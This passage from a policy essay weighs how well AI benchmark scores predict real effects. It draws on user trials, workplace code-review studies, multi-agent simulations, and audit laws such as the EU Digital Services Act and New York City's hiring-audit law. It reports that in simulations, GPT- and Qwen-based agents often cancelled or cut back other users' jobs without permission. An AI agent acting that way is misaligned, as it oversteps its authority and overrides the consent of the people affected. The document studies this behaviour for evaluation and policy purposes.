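On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because every group used one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the plan the researchers registered beforehand, which was to compare kinds of chatbot and kinds of conversation, not to determine whether using a chatbot at all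 makes people lonelier.

People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end, even after the researchers allowed for how they had felt at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to the chatbot more as a result.

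The comparisons between the groups are more reliable, though not perfect. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, although these advantages faded with heavy use. People given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Average use ranged from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for this difference makes the comparison less like a pure experiment, because the chatbot itself may have caused it.

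The trial also provides little evidence about very heavy use, because even the most active participant averaged under 28 minutes a day. Researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so any change in the first few days went unrecorded. With only about 109 people in each group, the half-percentage-point rise in depression from the earlier example would amount to about half a person per group.

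A study of a different kind of chatbot, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), had more favourable results. Participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot than before it, and they were clearly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The analysis left out people who didn't finish the week, some of whom may have found the chatbot unhelpful. Both studies could be right, since a chatbot can comfort someone after a conversation and still replace time with friends over several months. Neither study used a model from 2026, and a chatbot that retains information about its users for months may affect them differently.

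All nine groups in the OpenAI and MIT trial used the same underlying model, GPT-4o. A benchmark would have given the same score for every group, but the outcomes depended on the voice, the topic and the person. No test of the model's general ability could have predicted the differences between the groups.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Supporters of narrow laws are most concerned about tests for help with weapons, and there too, scores have differed from effects on people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2025 that randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups worked on the same series of laboratory tasks for eight weeks. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of Anthropic,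 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

These models did very well on biology benchmarks, and some had outperformed experts. Yet 5.2% of the people who could use them completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who couldn't. That difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that people with the models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

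The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because so few people in either group finished. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed without the models and 27% with them. At the actual completion rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Better models have come out since, and people have become more skilled at using them. The trial also covered only novices, whereas an expert can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

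### Scores that overstate benefit or danger

In medicine, programming and biology, the models looked more useful in tests than they were when people used them, at least at the time of the trials. The implications for a law depend on how it uses the test score.

A test that overstates danger, like the crude biology quiz mentioned earlier, does fairly little damage if a high score only leads to extra safeguards. Several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. If the tests exaggerated the danger, the companies spent money unnecessarily and legitimate biologists may have found the models less helpful.

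A high score is a much worse reason to permit something. A hospital that let patients consult a chatbot because it had passed a medical exam would be relying on the kind of evidence that the Oxford trial undermined. A capability threshold for dangerous models doesn't create this problem, but officials and buyers might take the same model's good score as proof that it is suitable for the public.

Letting user trials overrule capability tests for catastrophic risks would also be a mistake. Suppose a law treated a model as safe whenever a trial found no statistically significant benefit to novices. If the model actually doubled their odds of success, a trial with the statistical power of the biology study would miss the effect about 64% of the time, and the model would pass. If the model tripled the odds, it would still pass about 27% of the time. A law that accepts such trials as evidence of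 safety would need to set a minimum trial size, or require developers to use the top of the plausible range for the effect (2.62 in the biology trial) instead of the best estimate.

These trials mostly concern models with high scores, and they show that a high score doesn't guarantee a large effect. None of them contradicts the inability argument for capability tests, which relies on low scores.

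### Harms that the scores leave out

A test score can also fail to predict a harm because the test measures something unrelated to it. A stricter threshold doesn't help in that case. For example, a biology test can't show that a chatbot makes people dependent on it, wherever the threshold is set.

Regulators can adjust for an overstated score once somebody has compared it with results from users. If novices typically achieve half of what a test indicates, regulators can set the threshold accordingly. They can't make such an adjustment for a harm that the test doesn't measure, so the developer has to measure something else.

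A trial isn't always necessary. The warmer models' errors would show up in a test that included upset users with false beliefs, and a developer could run that test on every version. Such tests are cheaper than trials and should usually come first, but they measure only what the model writes, not what people do after reading it.

The case for user trials is therefore strongest for common harms that build up through ordinary use. It holds even if benchmarks are well made, because even a perfect test of medical knowledge would not show what happens when a patient leaves out a symptom. No trial can safely reproduce catastrophic harms in full, so for those harms capability tests remain the better basis for a decision before release, with uplift studies as a check on what the scores mean.

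### What would settle the question

Researchers still know little about whether users' results get better or worse as models' test scores rise. A single trial cannot answer this, because it covers one set of models at one time. Researchers would need to test several successive releases on the same tasks, each both alone and with users.

The following invented figures show two ways such a series could turn out. Suppose 41% of people choose suitable medical care without AI.

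| Release | Model alone | People using it, if scores predict little | People using it, if scores predict well |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 42% | 42% |
| Second | 75% | 43% | 53% |
| Third | 85% | 42% | 61% |
| Fourth | 92% | 44% | 66% |

In the last column, each gain of ten percentage points in the test goes with a gain of about seven or eight among users. A regulator could then estimate the effect of the next release from its score and ask for a user trial only occasionally. In the second-to-last column, the score rises by 32 points but users gain almost nothing, so the test could not replace a trial. With 1,000 users for each release, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, small enough to tell the two patterns apart.

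*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses part of this design. Novices with access to models worked on eight biology benchmarks, including several that developers use to test models alone. On those shared benchmarks, different tasks can't explain a gap between the novices' scores and the models' scores. However, only ten people took the written tests and 47 did the programming tasks. The study also leaves out physical laboratory work, where people may struggle most.

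Comparisons with people who have no AI will become harder, as METR found. It is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, using fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work either always or never with AI. The last option would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but more people might refuse to take part. For common chatbots, it may be more practical to compare the new version with the old one. That would show whether a release left users better or worse off, but not whether they would be better off without the product.

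Test scores may well predict some harms but not others. Once models become good at asking questions, their scores might predict the quality of medical decisions but not loneliness. A relationship between scores and outcomes that is found for one kind of product could also stop holding when the product changes. For example, figures from chatbots that only answer questions would not reliably predict the effects of an agent that books the appointment or orders the medicine itself, so developers would need new user trials for the agent.

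## Can effects on society be measured and traced to one model?

User trials can't show what happens when a whole profession starts using AI. A trial might show that a programmer finishes more work with a model, but not whether colleagues have time to check the extra code or whether anybody wants the resulting software. Researchers study such effects at the systemic-impact layer. If a law required developers to study them too, they would have to measure a change in a company, a market or a society and then work out how much of it their own model caused. Programming has unusually good records for both tasks, but even there researchers have been much better at measuring changes than at tracing them to a particular model.

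### Methods before and after release

Surveys are the simplest method. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) gathered 239 valid responses from people who review code, and 77.8% reported having more proposed changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Surveys can reveal burdens that companies don't record, but they rely on respondents to judge the size and cause of those burdens. Respondents can misjudge both. For example, the programmers in METR's study thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

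Official and commercial statistics record what people did, such as how many jobs employers filled or how many apps developers released. To find out whether AI caused a change, researchers look for natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a new law gives some people a technology earlier than others. Weidinger and colleagues warn that this method requires strong assumptions about how the event affected adoption and how adoption affected the outcome.

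Companies can also create a difference in access on purpose by giving a random group access first. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three such experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 programmers in total. Those who used an AI assistant that suggested code completed 26% more tasks, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 46%.

Simulations and forecasts are the main ways to study a widespread effect before it happens. Bengio and colleagues use scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to describe possible futures. But forecasts can be badly wrong. For example, experts greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the biology tasks with AI.

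| Method | Before release | After release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Starting conditions; effects of earlier models | Changes that people notice, such as a heavier workload | People may misjudge a change or its cause |
| Labour and usage statistics | Starting conditions | Size and timing of a change | Many other things change at the same time |
| Natural experiments | Effects of earlier models or similar technologies | Effect of having access | Suitable events are rare |
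| Randomised roll-outs | Effects within a small pilot | Effect of getting access earlier | Wide adoption may have different effects |
| Simulations | Ways in which harm could arise | Explanations to compare with real records | The simulated setting may leave out something important |
| Forecasts | A range of possible outcomes | Predictions to compare with events | Results depend on assumptions |

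### From coding scores to finished software

Suppose a regulator in late 2025 wanted to know how AI would change the software industry. Capability tests would have suggested a large effect, because Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, looked like a big advance in programming in both the company's own benchmarks and outside evaluations.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually check before it becomes part of the product. The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

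To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the team compared each person's output before and after they began using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same in that month. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from company-wide changes, some of which may also be due to AI.

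The extra code had to go through review. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. An experiment that gave AI to one programmer at a time would probably not show this, because reviewers fall behind only when many colleagues speed up at once.

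It is less clear whether the thinner review did any damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that figure doesn't count outages, flaws that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in five years.

A company can also double its pull requests without giving its customers twice as much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They estimated how much output rose at each stage of production after developers adopted AI tools.

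| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the figure for releases leaves out agents that work without supervision, because they cannot release software directly. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

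Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what is worth releasing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so more of one can replace very little of the other. If the two had equal weight at one stage of production, doubling the AI's output alone would raise that stage's total output by about 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

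The study was observational, so some developers may have adopted AI just as they began an ambitious project. The researchers reduced this problem by matching developers who had been equally active beforehand, and they checked the method on coding tools that don't use AI. They could not observe most software that companies write for their own use.

Even so, the two studies show that effects beyond the individual user can be measured, at least where people leave detailed records. They also show that a prediction based on coding scores could be far off. Releases may not always rise by about a sixth as much as commits, because bottlenecks can change. The company that He and colleagues studied eased one bottleneck within months by automating much of its review.

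### Similar code from different programmers

Some effects on society appear only when researchers compare many people's work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for programming competitions. Many programs use a "seed", a number that makes their random steps give the same results each time. Its value is usually arbitrary, but many programmers choose 42 because of a joke in a novel by Douglas Adams. The habit spread faster after ChatGPT was released, and by May 2026, 91.9% of submissions that set a seed used 42.

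The wording of the code also became more alike, but the contestants' approaches to the problems did not. Burtch suggests that people still choose the method and leave the small details to the AI. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), by contrast, participants who used AI converged on fewer strategies for short algorithmic tasks, though not for designing larger systems.

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent increase in similarity within 50 long-lived open-source projects, and code in the Java projects became less similar. This does not necessarily conflict with the Kaggle findings, because Kaggle contestants all solve the same problem from scratch, while people who work on an old project have to fit their code to what is already there.

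Shared coding habits can make widespread failures more likely even if each piece of code is as safe as before. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If their systems fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in a million. But if an AI model has led them all to use the same component, and the whole risk lies in that component, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail together. Testing any one company's code would give the same result in both cases.

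### Groups of agents

AI agents that act for different people can also interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five frontier models in 77 simulated scenarios. In each, several users wanted something from a limited shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Either one agent served all the users, or each user had their own agent. The researchers chose requests that a model could handle on its own, so that failures would mostly come from poor coordination.

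In one setting that continues the programming example, four users each want a correction to reach a shared product before a deadline, but the machines that test the code can't process all four in time. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 92% of the value of the best possible plan, while four separate agents achieved 81%. The separate agents rarely put the most valuable corrections first.

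With a shared computing budget, the gap was wider, at 64% compared with 30%. Agents in larger groups were also more passive, which no test of a single agent would reveal. When the number of agents rose from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

Agents built on the same model may also make the same choice at the same time. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, most agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Agents from two other model families also shifted but did not all settle on one road.

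These simulations matter for the law because developers can run them before release, unlike most other studies of effects on society. A developer could test a hundred copies of its own agent as easily as one.

The results are harder to generalise. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that the outcome depends heavily on scarcity, and that agents hardly ever overload a plentiful resource. Results also depend on the product built around the model. At the simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients in time and rebooked the patients they displaced in 70.5% of cases. Clearer instructions raised this to 95.3%, better than a single agent without those instructions. If a real clinic's agents failed in this way, the company that wrote their instructions might be mainly at fault.

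### Why one model's share is hard to isolate

Most people can choose among several companies' models, and many use more than one. Demirer and colleagues combined tools from GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI, so their estimates describe AI programming tools in general. Researchers who study public code have even less evidence, because a programmer who asks a chatbot for help and edits the answer usually leaves no sign of having done so.

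Better records might not be enough to trace effects to one model. One team tried to separate the effects of three Anthropic models released between September 2025 and February 2026. The company's logs did not show which model each person used, and AI use was rising across the company at every release. When the team tested an invented release in August 2025, a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The team thinks logs of each person's model use would probably not have solved the problem, because people adopted each model gradually while also using AI more.

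It is also getting harder to find people whom AI has not affected. If AI raises output by 50%, but 40% of the supposed non-users secretly use it, a comparison of the two groups will show a gain of only 25%. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier, but anything else that changed during the year can affect the result. In a study of one company by He and colleagues, the estimated average gain from adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the comparison used.

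Slow effects are even harder to attribute to one model, because newer models come out in the meantime. In the same study, developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of AI use and twice the earlier level after nine.

Even with perfect data, "the effect of one model" can mean either the harm done by that model or the amount by which total harm would fall if it were withdrawn. Suppose three models each have 30 million users and do every user the same small amount of harm. Each model accounts for a third of the total. But if one company withdrew its model and 80% of its users switched to a rival, the total harm would fall by less than 7%. Each of the three companies could therefore truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would achieve little.

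People also disagree about which effects are harmful. Some would call the drop in human code review dangerous, while others would call it sensible as long as the software works. Standard code is easier to maintain, but it may discourage new ideas and spread the same flaw widely. In the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, and the group usually did better when this happened. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether the legislature cares more about total output or about consent.

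### Estimating the risk under the Code

The Code of Practice requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk "stemming from the model". Suppose a developer classed reduced human review of code as such a risk, because a missed flaw could shut down hospitals or banks. It could estimate that risk from four numbers: how many additional code changes go into use without human review, how often such a change contains a serious flaw, how much damage a flaw does on average, and what share of those changes comes from its own model.

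If each number could be three times too high or too low, and the errors were independent, the result could plausibly be about nine times too high or too low. For a central estimate of €90 million a year, the range would be €10 million to €810 million.

The developer could probably use such a range to comply with the Code, as long as its methods were state of the art, because the Code accepts even a label such as "moderate". But the estimate would hardly help the developer decide whether to release the model. If the developer had set its limit for acceptable damage at €200 million, the true figure could easily be above or below it.

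This does not justify exempting social effects from the duty, because estimates of catastrophic risks are at least as uncertain. Nobody can calculate from past cases how often a chatbot helps to cause a pandemic, but the Code still requires an estimate. Catastrophic misuse can be easier to trace, because investigators who seized an attacker's computer might find out exactly which model had helped. Thinner review, job losses or a decline in public trust may not be traceable to any single conversation.

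### Measuring the whole market

It makes more sense to measure effects like these once for the whole market than to have each developer measure them separately. If five companies each surveyed programmers, they would mostly question the same people about the same change, and each would have a reason to blame its rivals' models. A shared study could be larger, use one definition of harm and continue when companies replace their models. Shared results would also fit the current Code, because Measure 3.1 already requires developers to gather information that is not specific to one model.

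However, market-wide figures can hide a bad product. If a model with a tenth of the market made serious flaws 50% more common in its users' code, and the other models had no effect, the overall rate would rise by only 5%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation. So developers would still need to report how much people use each model and for what, and to test whatever differs between models.

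Tests with groups of agents need both approaches. Each developer can test how copies of its own agent behave together, but in a real market its agents will also meet people and other companies' agents. When Ezaki and colleagues mixed 15 agents with five humans, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the humans' averaged 44, because the humans increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Developers could test such mixtures before release if they gave one another, or a neutral tester, early access to their agents. Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish 74 of their scenarios, which could be a starting point for these tests.

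### Data that would settle the question

Researchers would first need records of which model and version people used for each task, linked to outcomes that matter outside the AI industry, such as outages, sales, wages and employment. AI companies hold most of the usage records, while employers and governments hold most of the data on outcomes.

The most convincing evidence would come from giving whole companies access to a new model at random times. This would capture effects on colleagues, such as the extra reviewing, which an experiment with individuals misses. Suppose the annual growth in companies' software releases typically varied by 40 percentage points. With 100 companies in each group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 16 points, so they could probably detect an effect as large as the 30% rise in releases. To detect a difference of 5 points between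 one model and the next, they would need about 1,000 companies in each group. A moderately large study could therefore detect market-wide effects, but mostly not differences between similar models.

Unplanned interruptions could provide a cheaper test. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks in June 2026, companies that relied on them had to switch to other models or go without, while other companies could carry on as before. Researchers could use usage records to compare the two groups before, during and after the withdrawal. If review times or error rates at the affected companies changed when the models were withdrawn and changed back when they returned, that would be good evidence of an effect specific to those models. If the companies switched to a rival's model and nothing changed, regulators would learn more from measuring the market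 as a whole. A few weeks would be too short to reveal slow effects, such as the loss of entry-level jobs.

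## Who would do the wider testing, and would a legal duty work?

No single organisation could do all of this testing, because none has all the data. Weidinger and colleagues divide the work according to who is best placed to do it. Developers are mainly responsible for the capability layer because they know the model best and can change it. Companies that build products on a model are best placed to study its effects on users. Outsiders such as governments and user groups are often best placed to test the systemic-impact layer, because they know the fields where harm may occur and can track that harm for years.

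The table below sets out what each kind of organisation can see and do.

| Organisation | Capability | Human interaction | Systemic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | See the training data and unreleased versions; can run any test | Can run trials of their own products; see little of other companies' users | Know how much people use their models |
| Product makers | Can test their own filters, instructions and fine-tuning | See how customers use the product; can run trials on it | Hold detailed usage data, but only for their own product |
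| Public bodies | Can test released models, and others if a law or agreement gives them access | Can run field tests, especially in fields such as health | Hold health and employment statistics; can follow effects for decades |
| Independent researchers | Can question public versions; need permission for more | Can recruit volunteers; seldom see companies' records | Can run surveys and study public data; need companies' data to trace causes |

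This division is based on knowledge and access, and it doesn't take motive into account. The company best placed to see a harm may also have the most to lose by finding it. Weidinger and colleagues all worked for Google DeepMind, and their division leaves most of the long studies of society to others. But it still gives developers a lot of testing to do at the second layer when they also make the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

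The paper also names four conditions for evaluations to make a difference: they must exist, take place regularly, have real consequences, and become more standardised and independent. Two laws, one on large online platforms and one on hiring software, already impose comparable duties, but companies' compliance with both has been weak.

### Risk assessments by large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year their operators must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design and use of their services. They must also reduce those risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

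The Act's list of systemic risks includes "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", whether or not advanced technology causes them. A platform must therefore assess risks to mental health, which an AI developer can leave out under the Code of Practice.

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because the Act has no category for chatbots. The duties begin four months after designation, so OpenAI should have to assess ChatGPT's effects on mental well-being for the first time around the end of 2026. It is less clear whether the assessment must cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search for anything.

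The platforms' record suggests that such an assessment may contain little measurement. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed the reports that eight platforms released between August 2024 and January 2025. Regulators had given no guidance on method, and every platform took a different approach except Facebook and Instagram, which have the same owner. Readers could hardly use the reports to compare risks across platforms.

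The latest reports have similar weaknesses. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) write that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. For example, TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but did not clearly state how many AI-generated videos there were. It would have labelled about three quarters of them if there were 100 million, but less than 10% if there were a billion.

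The duty seems to affect which harms companies consider. Google's 2026 assessment added the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide and that they will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. No American frontier law requires developers to consider either risk. But companies can describe a risk in a way that suits them. X, which is under investigation over sexual images made with its own Grok chatbot, mostly treated such images as a problem of content made elsewhere.

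The audits have been tougher than one might expect, given that the companies pay for them. Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons for not checking every visitor's age and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. *Doing Audits Right* (2025) explains that under the Act, a company that fails an audit must take corrective measures, document them and undergo another evaluation. Pornhub has again refused to introduce the checks, and the auditor could not make it do so.

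The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. Proving that a platform failed to reduce a small effect on its users' mood would be much harder than proving that a toy is dangerous, which an inspector can do by buying one and testing it.

### Researchers' access to platform data

Outside researchers could check the companies' assessments if they had the data. X ended free access to its research tool for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to public and non-public data, but few have benefited so far.

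*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. By then, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data. Many other requests had failed or were still under review, and platforms disagreed about what counted as public data.

An applicant for non-public data must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interests, study a systemic risk, show that the data is not available elsewhere and meet strict security standards. A study of five platforms needs five applications. National regulators then question applicants over several rounds, and most cases go to the Irish regulator because most platforms have their EU base in Ireland. These rules protect users' privacy, and the first approvals may still come. Enforcement is also slow. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for opening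 its data to researchers and gave the company another six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

Researchers have asked for the results of companies' own experiments, in which platforms show different versions of a feature to different users. For chatbots, these could be the most useful records. If OpenAI had tested a more talkative version of ChatGPT on a random group of users, researchers could look for effects on how long or how late people used it without recruiting anyone, though they couldn't measure effects on loneliness this way.

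### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to a compulsory AI test. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on software to screen job applicants have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases, but the city's law sets no minimum.

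For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents a few months after the law took effect, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers software only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets one of these conditions, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can't distinguish an employer that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

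The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants. Even so, the published audits look too favourable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in a related study, people who work in auditing said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that level for some group. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

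Selective publication can greatly distort what the public sees. Suppose 50 of 100 tools have a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish 90% of the good audits but only 10% of the bad ones. The public would see 45 good results and five bad ones, and might conclude that 10% of tools have a problem when 50% do.

Employers also have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. The largest fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. If an employer thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that, withholding the result has an expected cost of about $11,000. If publishing a bad audit would raise its chance of losing a $5 million discrimination case by one percentage point, publishing has an expected cost of $50,000, so the employer would expect to save money by breaking the law.

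The risk of a fine was probably low. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency responsible for enforcement found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same material. Of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% never reached the agency. The agency had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better staff training and demonstrations of the software.

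### Why compliance was thin

The European and New York City laws have different weaknesses. The Digital Services Act leaves the method of assessment largely to the companies, although the Commission decides which services the strictest rules cover. A company that disagrees with the Commission has to go to court, as Amazon and Zalando did. Both lost and have appealed. New York City's law specified what to measure but let employers decide whether it applied to them.

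The EU's Code of Practice has both weaknesses for risks beyond the four it specifies, because developers largely decide which of these other risks to assess and how. But they must explain their choice of risks to the AI Office, which should make it harder to avoid the duty quietly.

New York's law also put the duty on companies that lacked the necessary information. Most employers rent their software, so neither they nor their auditors can examine how the vendor trained it. The city's rules were also vague on technical points. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that they required enough data for statistically significant results without specifying how to judge significance, and allowed artificial test data without a method for producing it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists common obstacles for auditors, including limited data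 access and disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

The city also relied on complaints from rejected applicants, who could rarely know they had anything to complain about because they don't see the software's score. Users of the chatbot that slightly raised depression would have the same problem, so a duty to study such effects would need a regulator that checks companies without waiting for complaints.

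### The new state audits

Several American states have tried to add independent checks to their frontier laws. Illinois has gone furthest, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

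The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the act and followed its own safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that this is a modest task because the auditor does not have to judge what the model can do or whether the safeguards are good enough. It adds that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor also could not fault a developer for never having studied its users.

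New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar audit requirement but lost it during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU centre. California's legislature also dropped audit clauses from SB 53 and from SB 243, the law on companion chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 813* (2026), quotes business groups that called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct audits and by what standards.

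The two laws Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 are supposed to provide those rules. AB 1405, which creates the register of auditors, also sets standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). As the bill stood in July, SB 813, which covers organisations that verify AI systems, also set up a commission to write two kinds of standard. The "minimum" standards cover compliance with existing state law, so they add no duty to study users. The "advanced" standards must take into account how a system performs in operation, which groups it affects and whether it needs review after release.

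These advanced standards could extend testing further into effects on users and society than the other new American rules could. The commission could write a standard for popular chatbots that included a trial with users. However, a company would not be liable merely for failing to meet it. The standard would have force only if a later law required companies to meet it, or if large customers, such as hospitals and schools, refused to buy products that didn't.

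The strictest American proposal, a Massachusetts bill, was still pending in early December. In July the state Senate voted to require independent evaluations of frontier models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would judge for themselves how dangerous a model was, regardless of the developer's framework, and their findings would be public (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The state could not use the findings to halt development. The House version does not require independent evaluations, and the bill lapses unless the two chambers agree on a text by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

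Even this proposal covers only catastrophes about as large as those in the other state laws. It would make capability tests more independent but would not extend them to ordinary users. Its schedule would also not suit a study of slow effects, because a one-year trial would span three rounds of evaluation.

### Outside evaluators under the Code and inside companies

The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to have independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. A developer that finds none must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

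The second exemption is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it weakens the incentive to train more of them. It would probably matter most for new subjects of testing. For example, a developer that needed an outside test of its chatbot's effects on depression might struggle to find a team that understood both clinical trials and frontier models. In principle the rule could cover the human-interaction layer, because it applies to any risk the developer has classed as systemic.

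Two companies have voluntarily gone further. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

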